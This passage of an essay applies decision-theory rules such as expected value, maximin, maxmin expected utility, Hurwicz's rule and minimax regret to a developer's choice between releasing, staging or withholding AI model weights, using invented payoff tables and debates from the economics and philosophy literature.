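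The economist Martin Weitzman argued that heavy tails can make expected-value calculations unusable. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), he asked how much consumption a society should give up now to guarantee itself one more unit in a future where it might be very poor. The society has only a finite number of observations for estimating how widely outcomes vary. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, which has thin tails, uncertainty about the curve's width gives the forecast a heavy tail.

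Let *y* be the logarithm of future consumption, so that disasters are large negative values of *y*. As disasters get worse, their probability shrinks only like a power of |*y*|, while the value of one more unit of consumption grows exponentially. The value grows faster than the probability shrinks, however many observations the society has, so the amount it should give up grows without limit as the lowest level of consumption it considers possible approaches zero. Weitzman calls this result the "dismal theorem".

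An analyst can avoid an infinite answer by assuming a floor below which consumption cannot fall, but then the answer depends on the floor. In one of Weitzman's examples, a society faces a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. It should give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid the danger if the floor is about a thousandth of present consumption, but only a third if the floor is about a hundredth. Weitzman mentioned pandemics, biotechnology and runaway computer systems as other dangers the theorem might cover, though he considered climate change more worrying.

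William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs extreme assumptions. The tail must be very fat compared with the society's aversion to risk, and the loss must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under the second assumption, humanity would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision, and real societies do not behave like that. Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem does not compare policies. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect what people do about the others.

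The same point applies to open weights, where the question is how much a release changes the tail. Greenblatt sees catastrophic risks in both choices, because releasing weights adds a risk of pandemics and withholding them leaves a higher risk of a takeover. If both expected losses were infinite, he could not determine which was worse by comparing them.

Weitzman had answered an earlier version of the criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He cared more about the basic idea than its mathematical form, and he argued that conventional estimates were fragile too, since small changes in the assumed damage from extreme warming led to very different advice. Antony Millner reviewed the dispute in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013). He showed that the theorem can be extended to choices between policies when none of them removes the danger completely,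 and he found the objections to fat tails unconvincing. He accepted the objection to unlimited losses, since with a different standard formula for utility, the average stays finite even when the tail is fat. In Millner's view, the remaining question is how bad a society considers a catastrophe to be, which is both an ethical and an empirical matter.

The world's population limits how many people a misuse disaster could kill, so expected deaths are finite, but rare, extreme outcomes can still account for much of the total. A yearly chance of one in 100,000 that a release leads to everyone's death would add about 82,000 expected deaths a year, nearly as many as Greenblatt's entire estimate. No forecaster can reliably distinguish that chance from one in a million. Some philosophers would treat all sufficiently small probabilities as zero, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's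 *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022). Weitzman considers such cut-offs arbitrary, which is a fair objection because a developer could pick the cut-off that gives the answer it wants. The heavy-tail argument does show that a single expected value for a release means little unless its author says how much of it comes from the rarest outcomes.

### Arbitrary priors and break-even probabilities

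Even with modest losses, the developer needs a value for *q*. Dominitz and Manski complain that people who use subjective probabilities often have little credible basis for choosing a prior. If one adviser puts *q* at 2% and another at 30%, the rule recommends immediate release under the first estimate, with an expected value of 90, and staged release under the second, with an expected value of 25.

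A developer who has no idea how likely the severe world is might treat all possible worlds as equally likely. With one mild world and one severe world, *q* is 50% and withholding is best. But if the developer splits the mild world in two, say according to whether small companies adopt the model, *q* falls to a third and staged release is best. The recommendation therefore depends on how the developer divides up the possible worlds, even when the danger is the same.

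A Bayesian, someone who reasons with subjective probabilities and updates them on evidence, can combine the two advisers' views. If the developer trusts them equally, *q* is 16%, and staged release is best, with an expected value of 46 against 20 for immediate release. Because the rule uses only this average, a firm 16% and a 16% averaged from widely different estimates lead to the same choice, although the disagreement would affect the value of gathering more evidence.

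Many critics think the confidence behind a probability should affect the choice. The statistician Dennis Lindley demanded that people who reject subjective probability say which axiom they reject, and some name the sure-thing principle. Their best-known case is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they consider black less likely than one in three. Yet most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single probability for black fits both choices. Strict Bayesians call this pattern a mistake, while critics consider it a reasonable preference for known odds.

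The Bayesians' strongest reply is that every choice already implies a range for *q*. With the payoffs in the worked example, immediate release makes sense on average only if *q* is below 8.6%, and withholding only if it is above 46.7%. A developer that publishes its weights and says the risk is unknowable is still acting as if *q* were below 8.6%. Stating that figure is more honest than hiding it, because critics can then challenge it. Greenblatt similarly thinks that companies that want to weaken their safety commitments on these weapons should publish a clear case that discusses the real downsides.

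Break-even probabilities also reduce how precisely the developer needs to estimate *q*. Immediate release is best whether *q* is 1% or 4%, so the developer can focus on whether *q* might exceed 8.6%. This helps less when the plausible range is wide. Someone who gives equal weight to 0.1% and 20% has an average *q* of just over 10%, which rules out immediate release, and almost all of that average comes from the 20% figure.

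The reply does not prove that the developer believes *q* is below 8.6%. A choice reveals a probability only if the chooser accepts the payoffs and maximizes expected value. A developer that withholds might think the severe world unlikely but much worse than −400, or it might be following a rule that does not use probabilities. Dominitz and Manski point out that decision theory does not rank expected value as more intelligent than maximin or minimax regret. A developer that rejects the break-even figure should be able to say whether it disputes the payoffs or the rule.

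## When should a developer guard against the worst case?

A developer that has no confidence in any value of *q* can ignore it and compare the options by their worst payoffs alone. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this rule, maximin, in a 1950 book. In the notation of Dominitz and Manski, it solves

max over *c* of [min over *s* of *w*(*c*, *s*)].

The inner minimum is an option's worst payoff. In the worked example, this is −400 for immediate release, −80 for staged release and 0 for withholding, so withholding is the maximin choice for any value of *q*.

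Maximin needs less information than expected value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that the chooser only has to rank the outcomes, so a developer doesn't have to decide whether a crippling attack is ten or a hundred times as bad as losing the benefits of openness. Splitting the mild world in two also doesn't change maximin's recommendation, although it did change the recommendation when the developer treated all worlds as equally likely.

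The drawback is that maximin ignores every payoff except the worst one for each option. If release were worth a million in the mild world instead of 100, maximin would still recommend withholding. It would also recommend withholding if staged release lost only 1 in the severe world, even though staged release would then have a higher expected value than withholding whenever *q* was below about 98.6%.

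### Harsanyi's objection

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) writes that maximin was the prevailing view among decision theorists for about ten years from the mid-1940s, until they noticed how often it led to unacceptable decisions. In his example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to an excellent one in Chicago. The worst result of staying is a poor job, and the worst result of going is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires the person to stay, however safe flying is and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

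He thinks the basic fault is a lack of continuity, because an event can determine the whole choice no matter how little probability the chooser gives it. In the worked example too, maximin keeps recommending withholding as *q* falls from 50% to one in a billion, then switches to immediate release if *q* reaches zero and the developer deletes the severe world.

Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but only when it does about as well as maximizing expected value. In the worked example, this happens when *q* is above 46.7% or slightly below it. He also accepts maximin as an approximation in practical work, such as designing income taxes, because it depends less on exact comparisons between people's utilities.

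The Chicago example is persuasive partly because everyone knows that plane crashes are rare. Economists have similarly objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, replies that this objection assumes the chooser has probabilities, which is the point in dispute. He concedes that the objection can work when the chooser knows a range. If the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, even the top of the range is small, and treating the disaster as certain is hard to defend.

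Harsanyi was criticizing the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue for principles of justice. One of those principles is that a society's institutions should be judged by how its worst-off members fare. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insists that this standard of fairness and the rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". A developer applying the fairness standard to open weights would look for the people who end up worst off, who might be patients of a hospital under cyberattack or people who cannot afford a hosted model, whereas one using maximin as a decision rule would look for the world with the worst total of everyone's gains and losses.

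### Conditions for precaution

Rawls agreed that maximin is a poor guide to most choices under uncertainty, but he defended it for an imaginary choice in which people select the basic rules of their society without knowing their place in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that this choice is unusually grave and that nobody can repeat or renegotiate it. Rawls compared caution in this choice to buying insurance, which people do even if they aren't timid by nature. Harsanyi's examples show only that maximin is often irrational.

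The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's defence into a principle for public policy in "A Core Precautionary Principle" in 2006. He imagined a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. In one, a person gets either $100 or a bullet, and in the other, either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Choosing the second seems sensible because an extra $50 matters so little beside the danger of being shot. Gardiner would use maximin when four conditions hold, three of them from Rawls:

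1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The chooser cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Many statements of the precautionary principle are less demanding. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A developer could apply that idea to AI and still choose staged release. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions about precaution, and offers a handful of practices from navigation as a better match.

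In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but finds it attractive in four situations. The first is when the worst case is fairly likely, and the second is when it is so bad that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already favours preventing it. The third is when risks are heavy-tailed, and the fourth is when there are no probabilities at all. Only the fourth gives maximin a justification clearly separate from expected value.

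In a later article, Sunstein also questions whether maximin adds much when Gardiner's conditions hold. If people can remove a possible catastrophe at almost no cost, they hardly need a theory to see that they should. Real disputes are usually about expensive precautions. Sunstein also imagines a society facing up to a thousand possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities. Paying to eliminate even one might leave it no money to address very serious dangers it knows are 90% likely.

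### Do the conditions hold for open weights?

Forecasts differ so widely that a developer can fairly say it has no reliable probability of misuse. Still, its position is closer to what Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty than to complete ignorance. Under bounded uncertainty, the chooser knows the range in which a probability lies but not where in that range it falls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later gave the lack of probabilities only a minor role and based his argument on the other two conditions.

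Cyber misuse is a credible threat, given what GLM-5.3 can already do. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker, since language models did not clearly help novices in the laboratory trial.

Credibility is hard to judge without bringing probability back in. Sunstein observes that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made some estimate of its likelihood. David Resnik's test, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, instead counts a threat as plausible if scientific arguments support it, for instance by analogy or precedent. A threat could pass this test and still be extremely unlikely.

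Ignoring threats below a minimum probability would be a more definite rule, but Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring improbable states makes choices depend on how the chooser describes the world. Suppose a developer ignores every threat below 1%. It would take a 3% chance of a biological attack seriously if it listed the attack as one threat, but would ignore it if it listed six pathogens separately at 0.5% each.

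Most people would find a pandemic or a crippling cyberattack unacceptable, which counts against immediate release. Maximin also rules out staged release, but it is less clear whether the outcome there is unacceptable. Some people may accept its average loss of 80 in the severe world, but when the steps miss the danger, the result is the same catastrophe that immediate release could cause.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. For a hospital that wants to keep its records on its own machines, open weights are more than a trivial extra, and Greenblatt put great value on them for safety research. The condition is easier to meet on Jonathan Aldred's interpretation, under which people care little for the gains if some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. But a developer that accepts the payoffs in the worked example cannot use this argument, because those payoffs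 imply that the benefits of release are worth some chance of the severe world.

Sunstein suggests a rougher test, which weighs how much worse one option's worst case is against how much the chooser would give up to avoid it. Suppose one option yields 10 at best and −5 at worst, while another yields 15 or −6. The first is attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, and the second is attractive if that difference hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10.

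In the worked example, a developer that moves from immediate to staged release does 30 worse in the mild world and 320 better in the severe one. Moving from staged release to withholding makes it do another 70 worse in the mild world and only 80 better in the severe one. Precaution is therefore a strong argument against immediate release but a weak one against staged release.

This test requires the developer to know how much worse one outcome is than another, so it lacks one of maximin's advantages. It also depends implicitly on probability. The ratios of 30 to 320 and 70 to 80 are equivalent to the break-even points of 8.6% and 46.7%, so a developer that is willing to give up 30 to save 320 is acting as if *q* were above 8.6%.

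As another possible compromise, a developer could set a floor by refusing any option with a payoff below −100, and choose among the rest by expected value. That would exclude immediate release, and the developer would choose staged release if *q* were below 46.7%. Sunstein cites research by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which most people favored a similar rule when asked how to distribute goods in a society. They wanted the highest average that left nobody below a decent minimum.

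### Adding a third world

Withholding guarantees a payoff of zero only because the table has two worlds. Attackers might get an equivalent model whatever the developer does, perhaps by stealing one, while most defenders have to rely on what developers publish. The table below adds a world where this happens, again with invented numbers.

| Option | Mild world | Severe world | Attackers equipped anyway | Worst payoff |
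|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Release | +100 | −400 | −50 | −400 |
| Staged release | +70 | −80 | −150 | −150 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | −450 | −450 |

In the new world, immediate release has the smallest loss because defenders get the model at once. Many of them have to wait under staged release, and they don't get it at all if the developer withholds it. A developer using maximin would now choose staged release, and withholding has the lowest worst-case payoff of the three options.

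Precaution can thus count against withholding as well as release. Sunstein, in *The Paralyzing Principle*, argues that social questions carry risks on all sides, so a person who tried to take precautions against everything could not take any step, or even stand still. A ban on any option that might end badly would rule out all three options here, and so would a floor of −100, since no option stays above it. Maximin avoids this paralysis because it ranks the bad outcomes, but it no longer automatically favours the most restrictive option.

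The new world changes maximin's recommendation, however unlikely that world is, because it reverses the worst-case ranking of staged release and withholding. Suppose the severe world has a probability of 20% and the new world 1%. The expected values then barely change, with staged release falling from 40 in the original table to 37.8 and withholding from 0 to −4.5.

The sizes of the losses also matter. If immediate release would lose 4,000 in the severe world and staged release 800, withholding would again have the best worst-case payoff, at −450. The developer might also improve withholding by giving trusted defenders hosted access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. If that reduced the loss in the third world to less than 150, maximin would recommend withholding under the original payoffs too.

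Even the choice of zero can change which option maximin recommends. An analyst might set withholding at zero in every world and record only how the other options differ from it. In the third world, release would then score +400 and staged release +300. The worst payoffs would be −400 for release, −80 for staged release and 0 for withholding, so maximin would recommend withholding. Adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one world does not affect which option has the highest expected value, but it can change which has the best worst case. Someone who uses maximin must therefore measure every world from the same zero and include harm that happens whatever the developer does. If withholding is instead set at zero in every world, it wins unless some other option does at least as well in all of them.

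How finely the developer divides the worlds has a similar effect. If they split the severe world into the outcomes behind its average, such as the −4,900 and +100 used earlier, the worst payoff of immediate release becomes −4,900. Staged release, which misses the danger one time in five, has a worst payoff of −980. Withholding then has the best worst payoff, −450, unless the developer also divides the third world and finds a worse outcome there.

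The set of states can affect the choice under other rules too, as Dominitz and Manski warn, but under maximin an added state can decide the choice however unlikely it is. Opponents of release can add states with ever worse attacks, and supporters can add states where defenders badly need the model. Gardiner's requirement that threats be credible is the only check on either side, so it has to apply equally to both.

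### Maxmin expected utility

A developer may be unable to settle on one value of *q* but willing to rule some out. Maxmin expected utility lets it use a range. For each option, the developer calculates the expected value under the least favourable probability in the range, then picks the option with the highest result. The table gives the lowest expected values for three ranges of *q*, using the original two worlds.

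| Accepted range of *q* | Release | Staged release | Withhold | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.1% to 5% | 75 | 62.5 | 0 | Release |
| 1% to 20% | 0 | 40 | 0 | Staged release |
| 1% to 50% | −150 | −5 | 0 | Withhold |

Release and staged release both get worse as *q* rises, so only the top of the range affects the choice. A developer with a range of 0.1% to 20% would make the same choice as one with a range of 15% to 20%. A range with a single value gives the same choice as maximizing expected value, and a range from 0% to 100% gives the same choice as maximin.

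In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule a foundation by weakening the standard independence axiom. That axiom says that a person who prefers one option to another must still prefer it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when the third option has the same value in every state. They also assumed aversion to uncertainty, meaning that someone indifferent between two options finds a random mixture of them at least as good as either. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy these and a few more basic axioms chooses as if applying maxmin expected utility to some set of probabilities.

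Ellsberg's urn shows why a person might want to guard against the worst case. A third of the balls are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Under the least favourable mix, a bet on red still wins a third of the time, while a bet on black never wins. A bet on "black or yellow" wins two thirds of the time, but a bet on "red or yellow" may win only a third. Someone who judges each bet by its worst case will therefore prefer red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as people commonly do.

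Some of the rule's recommendations are much better supported than others. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a preference objectively rational if the chosen option has at least as high an expected value under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its minimum expected value over the set is at least as high. If *q* ranges from 0.1% to 5%, immediate release beats both alternatives throughout. If the range is 1% to 20%, staged release beats withholding throughout but beats immediate release only where *q* is above 8.6%. If the range is 1% to 50%, withholding beats staged release only in the top few percentage points. By withholding, the developer gives up an expected value of 68.5 at 1% to avoid an expected loss of 5 at 50%.

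Raising the top of the range from 46% to 47% would change the decision from staged release to withholding. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2012) object to the sharp boundary any such set draws between possible and impossible probabilities. Few developers could explain why they treat 46% as possible but rule out 47%.

Halpern and Leung also show that a set of probabilities can fail to respond to evidence. In their example, a delivery robot falls downstairs with 1,000 cupcakes and considers two hypotheses, that one cupcake is broken or that ten are. A passer-by reports that the first 990 are intact. This should make ten broken cupcakes seem very unlikely, but if the robot updates each hypothesis separately, it is left with the same two hypotheses as before. A developer whose range for *q* runs from 0% to 100% has the same problem,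 since no test result can move either end. Halpern and Leung propose weighting each probability by how well it predicted the evidence.

The third world can change the recommendation here too, but now its probability matters. Suppose the developer keeps the range of 1% to 50% for the severe world and allows the third world any probability up to some limit. The recommendation changes from withholding to staged release only if that limit exceeds about 2.2%, whereas under maximin any nonzero probability would be enough.

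### Hurwicz's rule

People can be cautious about bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes ambiguity aversion, which leads people to act as if unknown probabilities were unfavourable, from risk avoidance, which leads them to give worse scenarios more attention. Better evidence about *q* would reduce caution that comes from ambiguity aversion, but not necessarily caution that comes from risk avoidance.

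Under a rule proposed by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, the developer sets the degree of caution directly by giving each option's worst payoff a weight α between 0 and 1 and its best payoff the remaining weight, 1 − α. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists this rule beside maximin, minimax regret and equal probabilities as one of four criteria for choosing without known probabilities. In the two-world table, immediate release scores 100(1 − α) − 400α, or 100 − 500α. For all three options, the score is the expected-value formula with α in place of *q*, so the break-even points are again 8.6% and 46.7%. The formulas match because immediate and staged release both do best in the mild world and worst in the severe one.

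The two numbers still mean different things. The developer should revise *q* when a test shows that the model is safer than expected, but need not change α, because it represents an attitude. A critic can ask for the evidence behind a *q* of 30%, but defending an α of 30% requires an argument about how cautious a developer ought to be with other people's safety.

The match no longer holds in the three-world table. Staged release scores 70 − 220α and withholding scores −450α, while immediate release still scores 100 − 500α. Immediate release is best when α is below about 10.7%, and staged release is best above that. Withholding comes last at every value of α because it has the lowest best payoff and the lowest worst payoff, and the rule uses only those two payoffs.

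An α of 1 gives maximin, and an α of 0 gives maximax, which compares only the best payoffs. Immediate release ranks first under maximax in both tables. Sunstein thinks maximax can be reasonable when two options have similar worst cases and one has a far better best case. Immediate release and withholding nearly meet this condition in the three-world table, with worst payoffs of −400 and −450, but staged release has a much milder worst case than either.

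### Worst-case testing and worst-case choice

Before publishing weights, a developer can test the worst case by removing the model's safeguards and training it to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI has done. Running this test does not commit the developer to maximin, because the test provides evidence about the payoffs and the likely state of the world, and the developer still needs a rule for turning that evidence into a choice.

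A developer that maximizes expected value has good reason to test its model with the safeguards removed, because people who download the weights can remove them by retraining the model. A test with the safeguards intact would measure a model that determined attackers would not use.

The rules respond differently to the result. Suppose a reassuring test lowers *q* from 20% to 5%. The option with the highest expected value changes from staged to immediate release, as does the best option under maxmin expected utility if the top of the range falls by that much. Maximin still recommends withholding unless the developer is willing to rule out the severe world completely. Withholding would have the better worst-case payoff even if the test showed that release would lose only 20 in that world instead of 400.

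The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes precautionary principles about what to do from those about what to believe. Some authors would give evidence of serious danger more weight than evidence of safety, but critics reply that this distorts people's beliefs over time. Worst-case testing can avoid this problem if the developer reports the result as an estimate of the most that attackers could do with the model, rather than a forecast of what they will do. That estimate depends on the testers' effort and may prove too low if attackers later find better methods.

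The distortion returns if the developer combines the most dangerous capability with the largest plausible number of attackers and the worst plausible outcome, then treats the result as an average. If each assumption has a 5% chance of being true and the three are independent, the chance that all three are true is one in 8,000.

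## What does minimizing the largest regret recommend?

Maximin takes no account of the benefits a developer gives up by being cautious. Leonard Savage, whose axioms later gave expected value its best-known foundation, had described a rule that does in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). The rule compares each option with the best available option in the same world, and the shortfall is the option's regret:

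regret of *c* in *s* = [max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*)] − *w*(*c*, *s*).

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret here is just a difference between two payoffs, whatever anybody feels about it.

In the mild world of the worked example, the best payoff is +100, from immediate release. Subtracting each option's payoff from 100 gives regrets of 0 for release, 30 for staged release and 100 for withholding. In the severe world, the best payoff is 0, from withholding, and the regrets are 400, 80 and 0, in the same order.

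| Option | Regret in mild world | Regret in severe world | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Release | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Staged release | 30 | 80 | 80 |
| Withhold | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Minimax regret recommends staged release, which has the smallest number in the last column. Maximin recommended withholding because it can never score below zero. But withholding does produce regret in the mild world, where people go without an open model that would have done little harm. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of research on policy choice, suggests thinking of the largest regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay.

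### Forgone benefits and unavoidable losses

If immediate release were worth a million in the mild world, minimax regret would recommend it, but maximin would not. The largest regret of immediate release would still be 400, while that of each of the other two options would be about a million.

Minimax regret also ignores losses that no option can prevent. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) describe a planner whose scenarios include a disaster in which every option does badly. Maximin picks the option that is least bad in the disaster, even if it is only slightly better there and means giving up large gains in every other scenario. Minimax regret counts the disaster only to the extent that the planner's choice changes the outcome there.

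Minimizing the largest regret avoids one of maximin's difficulties in the three-world table, where attackers might get an equivalent model anyway. The payoffs in the third world were −50, −150 and −450, so the regrets are 0, 100 and 400. Staged release has a largest regret of 100, compared with 400 for each of the other options. Setting the payoff of withholding to zero in every world changed maximin's recommendation, but it doesn't change the regrets.

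Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. Maximin averaged a cost of 0.343 and minimax regret 0.329. Minimizing expected cost would give 0.325, the lowest possible average, so minimax regret came close without using the probabilities. Real release decisions are not random draws, and the two scenarios may be far from equally likely.

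### Manski's case for the rule

Manski recommends minimax regret for identification problems, where the data fit several accounts of the world. The rule lets a decision maker consider all those accounts without picking one as true or assigning them probabilities.

He contrasts minimizing the largest regret with the usual way of judging a new medical treatment. Researchers test the treatment against the existing one and limit the chance of wrongly adopting it to 5%, but they typically accept a 10% to 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it. These limits stay the same whether a mistake would harm patients a little or a lot. A developer that withholds its weights until it has proof of safety is similarly biased toward one option, and so is one that publishes unless somebody proves danger.

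Regret is calculated the same way for both mistakes. Manski shows that when someone uses test results to choose between two treatments, the regret in each state is the probability of choosing the worse treatment multiplied by the resulting loss. The regret of 80 for staged release is likewise a one-in-five chance multiplied by a loss of 400.

Minimax regret can also depend on evidence that has no effect on maximin's recommendation. In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024), a planner knows average welfare under the current policy, but votes reveal only a range for average welfare under a proposed one. The bottom of that range is always below the known value, so maximin keeps the current policy however people vote. With welfare measured from 0 to 1, minimax regret favours the new policy if the share of voters who prefer it exceeds average welfare under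 the current one. Withholding has a similar advantage under maximin in the two-world table, because its payoff is known and release might do worse.

### When an unchosen option changes the choice

Suppose the developer considers only staged release and withholding. The best payoff in the mild world is now 70, so withholding has a regret of 70 there and staged release has none. In the severe world, staged release still has a regret of 80. The largest regrets are 80 for staged release and 70 for withholding, so the developer withholds the weights.

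Adding immediate release raises the best payoff in the mild world to 100. Withholding's largest regret rises to 100, while that of staged release stays at 80 because it comes from the severe world. The developer therefore switches to staged release, even though it would never choose immediate release. When withholding and immediate release are the only two options, withholding wins with a largest regret of 100, compared with 400 for immediate release. So withholding beats each alternative on its own but loses when all three options are available.

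This could matter for regulation. If a government banned immediate release but allowed staged release, a developer following this rule would switch from staged release to withholding the weights, even though it had never intended to release them immediately.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this in 1954. He thought an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Expected value and maximin both satisfy it, because each scores an option using only that option's payoffs. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three scenarios where pairwise comparisons using minimax regret form a cycle, ranking *y* above *x*, *z* above *y* and *x* above *z*.

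### What the axioms require

John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) was among the first papers to compare such rules by the axioms they satisfy. His row adjunction axiom, which is Chernoff's condition in terms of the payoff table, is that adding a row should not change the ranking of the existing rows.

Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show what a chooser gains by giving up this axiom. They start from six conditions that both maximin and minimax regret satisfy, including that neither the names of the worlds nor listing the same world twice should matter. If the payoffs possible in different worlds overlap, maximin is the only rule that also satisfies row adjunction and a weak independence condition. Minimax regret is the only rule that also satisfies a weaker form of row adjunction and a stronger independence condition.

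Under the stronger condition, a risk that the chooser can't influence should not affect the choice. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival publishes first, making the developer's decision irrelevant. Every regret is then halved, so the developer's choice under minimax regret stays the same. Its choice under maximin may change, because the harm from the rival's release could change which world gives an option its worst payoff.

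Under the weaker form of row adjunction, a new option can change the ranking of the others only if it is strictly better than all of them in some world. Adding the licence that forbids misuse, with payoffs of +95 and −400, therefore does not change the ranking of the other options if immediate release is already on the list. Later axiomatic work by Takashi Hayashi, Jörg Stoye and others kept this condition. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) extends Stoye's version to plans that depend on data the chooser has not yet seen.

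Some theorists consider Chernoff's objection decisive. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) finds the case for rejecting minimax regret under ignorance convincing, because the rule violates the first of four axioms by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz. But under some technical conditions, anyone who accepts all four axioms must ignore every payoff except each option's best and worst.

A different formula based on regret would not solve the problem. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with three or more options, any rule that minimizes a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets either violates Chernoff's condition or is equivalent to maximizing expected value with some fixed set of probabilities.

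### Regret relative to what was possible

Defenders reply that the loss from choosing badly must depend on what else the chooser could have done. A developer that withholds the weights in the mild world gives up 100 if it could have released them immediately, but only 70 if staged release was the most it could do.

Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, argues that advice should help people with the choice they actually face. In his example, a farmer deciding what to plant wants a good profit from the crops available and has no reason to care whether the decision would be consistent with a choice made from a different list of crops. Manski adds that Chernoff offered only his own intuition as an argument and never showed that minimax regret leads to worse outcomes.

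The reply is persuasive when the facts settle which options are on the list, as they roughly do for the farmer. A developer's list depends on what counts as available. Immediate release may be technically possible but illegal, or legal but unacceptable to the company's board. The regrets depend on whether the developer includes such an option, and the rule provides no way to decide that.

### Steering the result through the list

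Someone who favors one option can make it the minimax regret choice by adding a suitable new option to the list. Anderson and Zachary prove that this is possible if the favored option is strictly the best in at least one scenario. In the worked example, a supporter of openness could propose publishing the training data and code along with the weights, with invented payoffs of +500 in the mild world and −1,000 in the severe one. An opponent could propose withdrawing hosted access as well as withholding the weights. That might gain 50 in the severe world, where even hosted models enable some misuse, and lose 500 in the mild one.

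| Options considered | Release | Staged release | Withhold | Added option | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Staged release and withholding | – | 80 | 70 | – | Withhold |
| Original three | 400 | 80 | 100 | – | Staged release |
| Original three, plus publishing data and code | 400 | 430 | 500 | 1,000 | Release |
| Original three, plus withdrawing hosted access | 450 | 130 | 100 | 600 | Withhold |

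The numbers are largest regrets. Each proposal has the highest number in its row, so this rule ranks it last, but adding it still gives its supporter the desired result. Adding either proposal would not change the ranking of the original three options by expected value.

This danger is practical, since Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to decide each year which network reinforcements to start. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms could game such a process when planners choose between their projects. They suggest comparing each option with the median payoff in each scenario instead of the best, since one extreme option has less effect on the median. In the worked example, this would keep staged release as the choice after the first proposal, but the second proposal would still lead to withholding, with a largest shortfall of 35 against 40.

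Control over the evidence can have a similar effect. *Identification Design* (2025) proves that in standard models of treatment effects, someone who designs the evidence can lead a regret minimizer to choose any option, whatever the truth is. If the same holds for safety tests, a developer that chooses the tests could lead a regulator using this rule to whichever decision the developer prefers.

The result no longer holds if the regret minimizer can mix options. A health planner can do this by giving some patients one treatment and some the other, and Manski shows that minimax regret favours such a split. A developer can't divide a release in this way, but it could choose by lottery. A two-thirds chance of staged release and a one-third chance of withholding would have an expected regret of 53.3 in both worlds, lower than the maximum of 80 for staged release alone. However, the developer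 would find it hard to defend a lottery to the victims of an attack.

### Harm and benefit figures still matter

Minimax regret doesn't require a value for *q*, but unlike maximin, it requires the developer to specify how large the lost benefits of openness are relative to the damage from attacks.

Staged release beats withholding only because its largest regret is 80, compared with 100 for withholding. If the steps missed the danger more than one time in four, staged release's largest regret would rise above 100 and the developer would withhold the weights. The developer would also withhold them if, in the severe world, immediate release would lose 4,000 and staged release would lose 800. If delay alone caused a loss of more than 400 in the mild world, the developer would choose immediate release. People who accept the rule can therefore still disagree about whether to release the weights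 if they disagree about these figures.

With two options and two worlds, minimizing the largest regret always gives the same choice as expected value with *q* at 50%, so leaving out *q* also doesn't make the rule neutral about how likely the worlds are. It picks withholding over staged release when they are the only options, because expected value favours withholding whenever *q* is above 46.7%. A developer that considers the severe world very unlikely has good reason to object to the rule, as Harsanyi did to maximin, because it ignores how unlikely a danger is.

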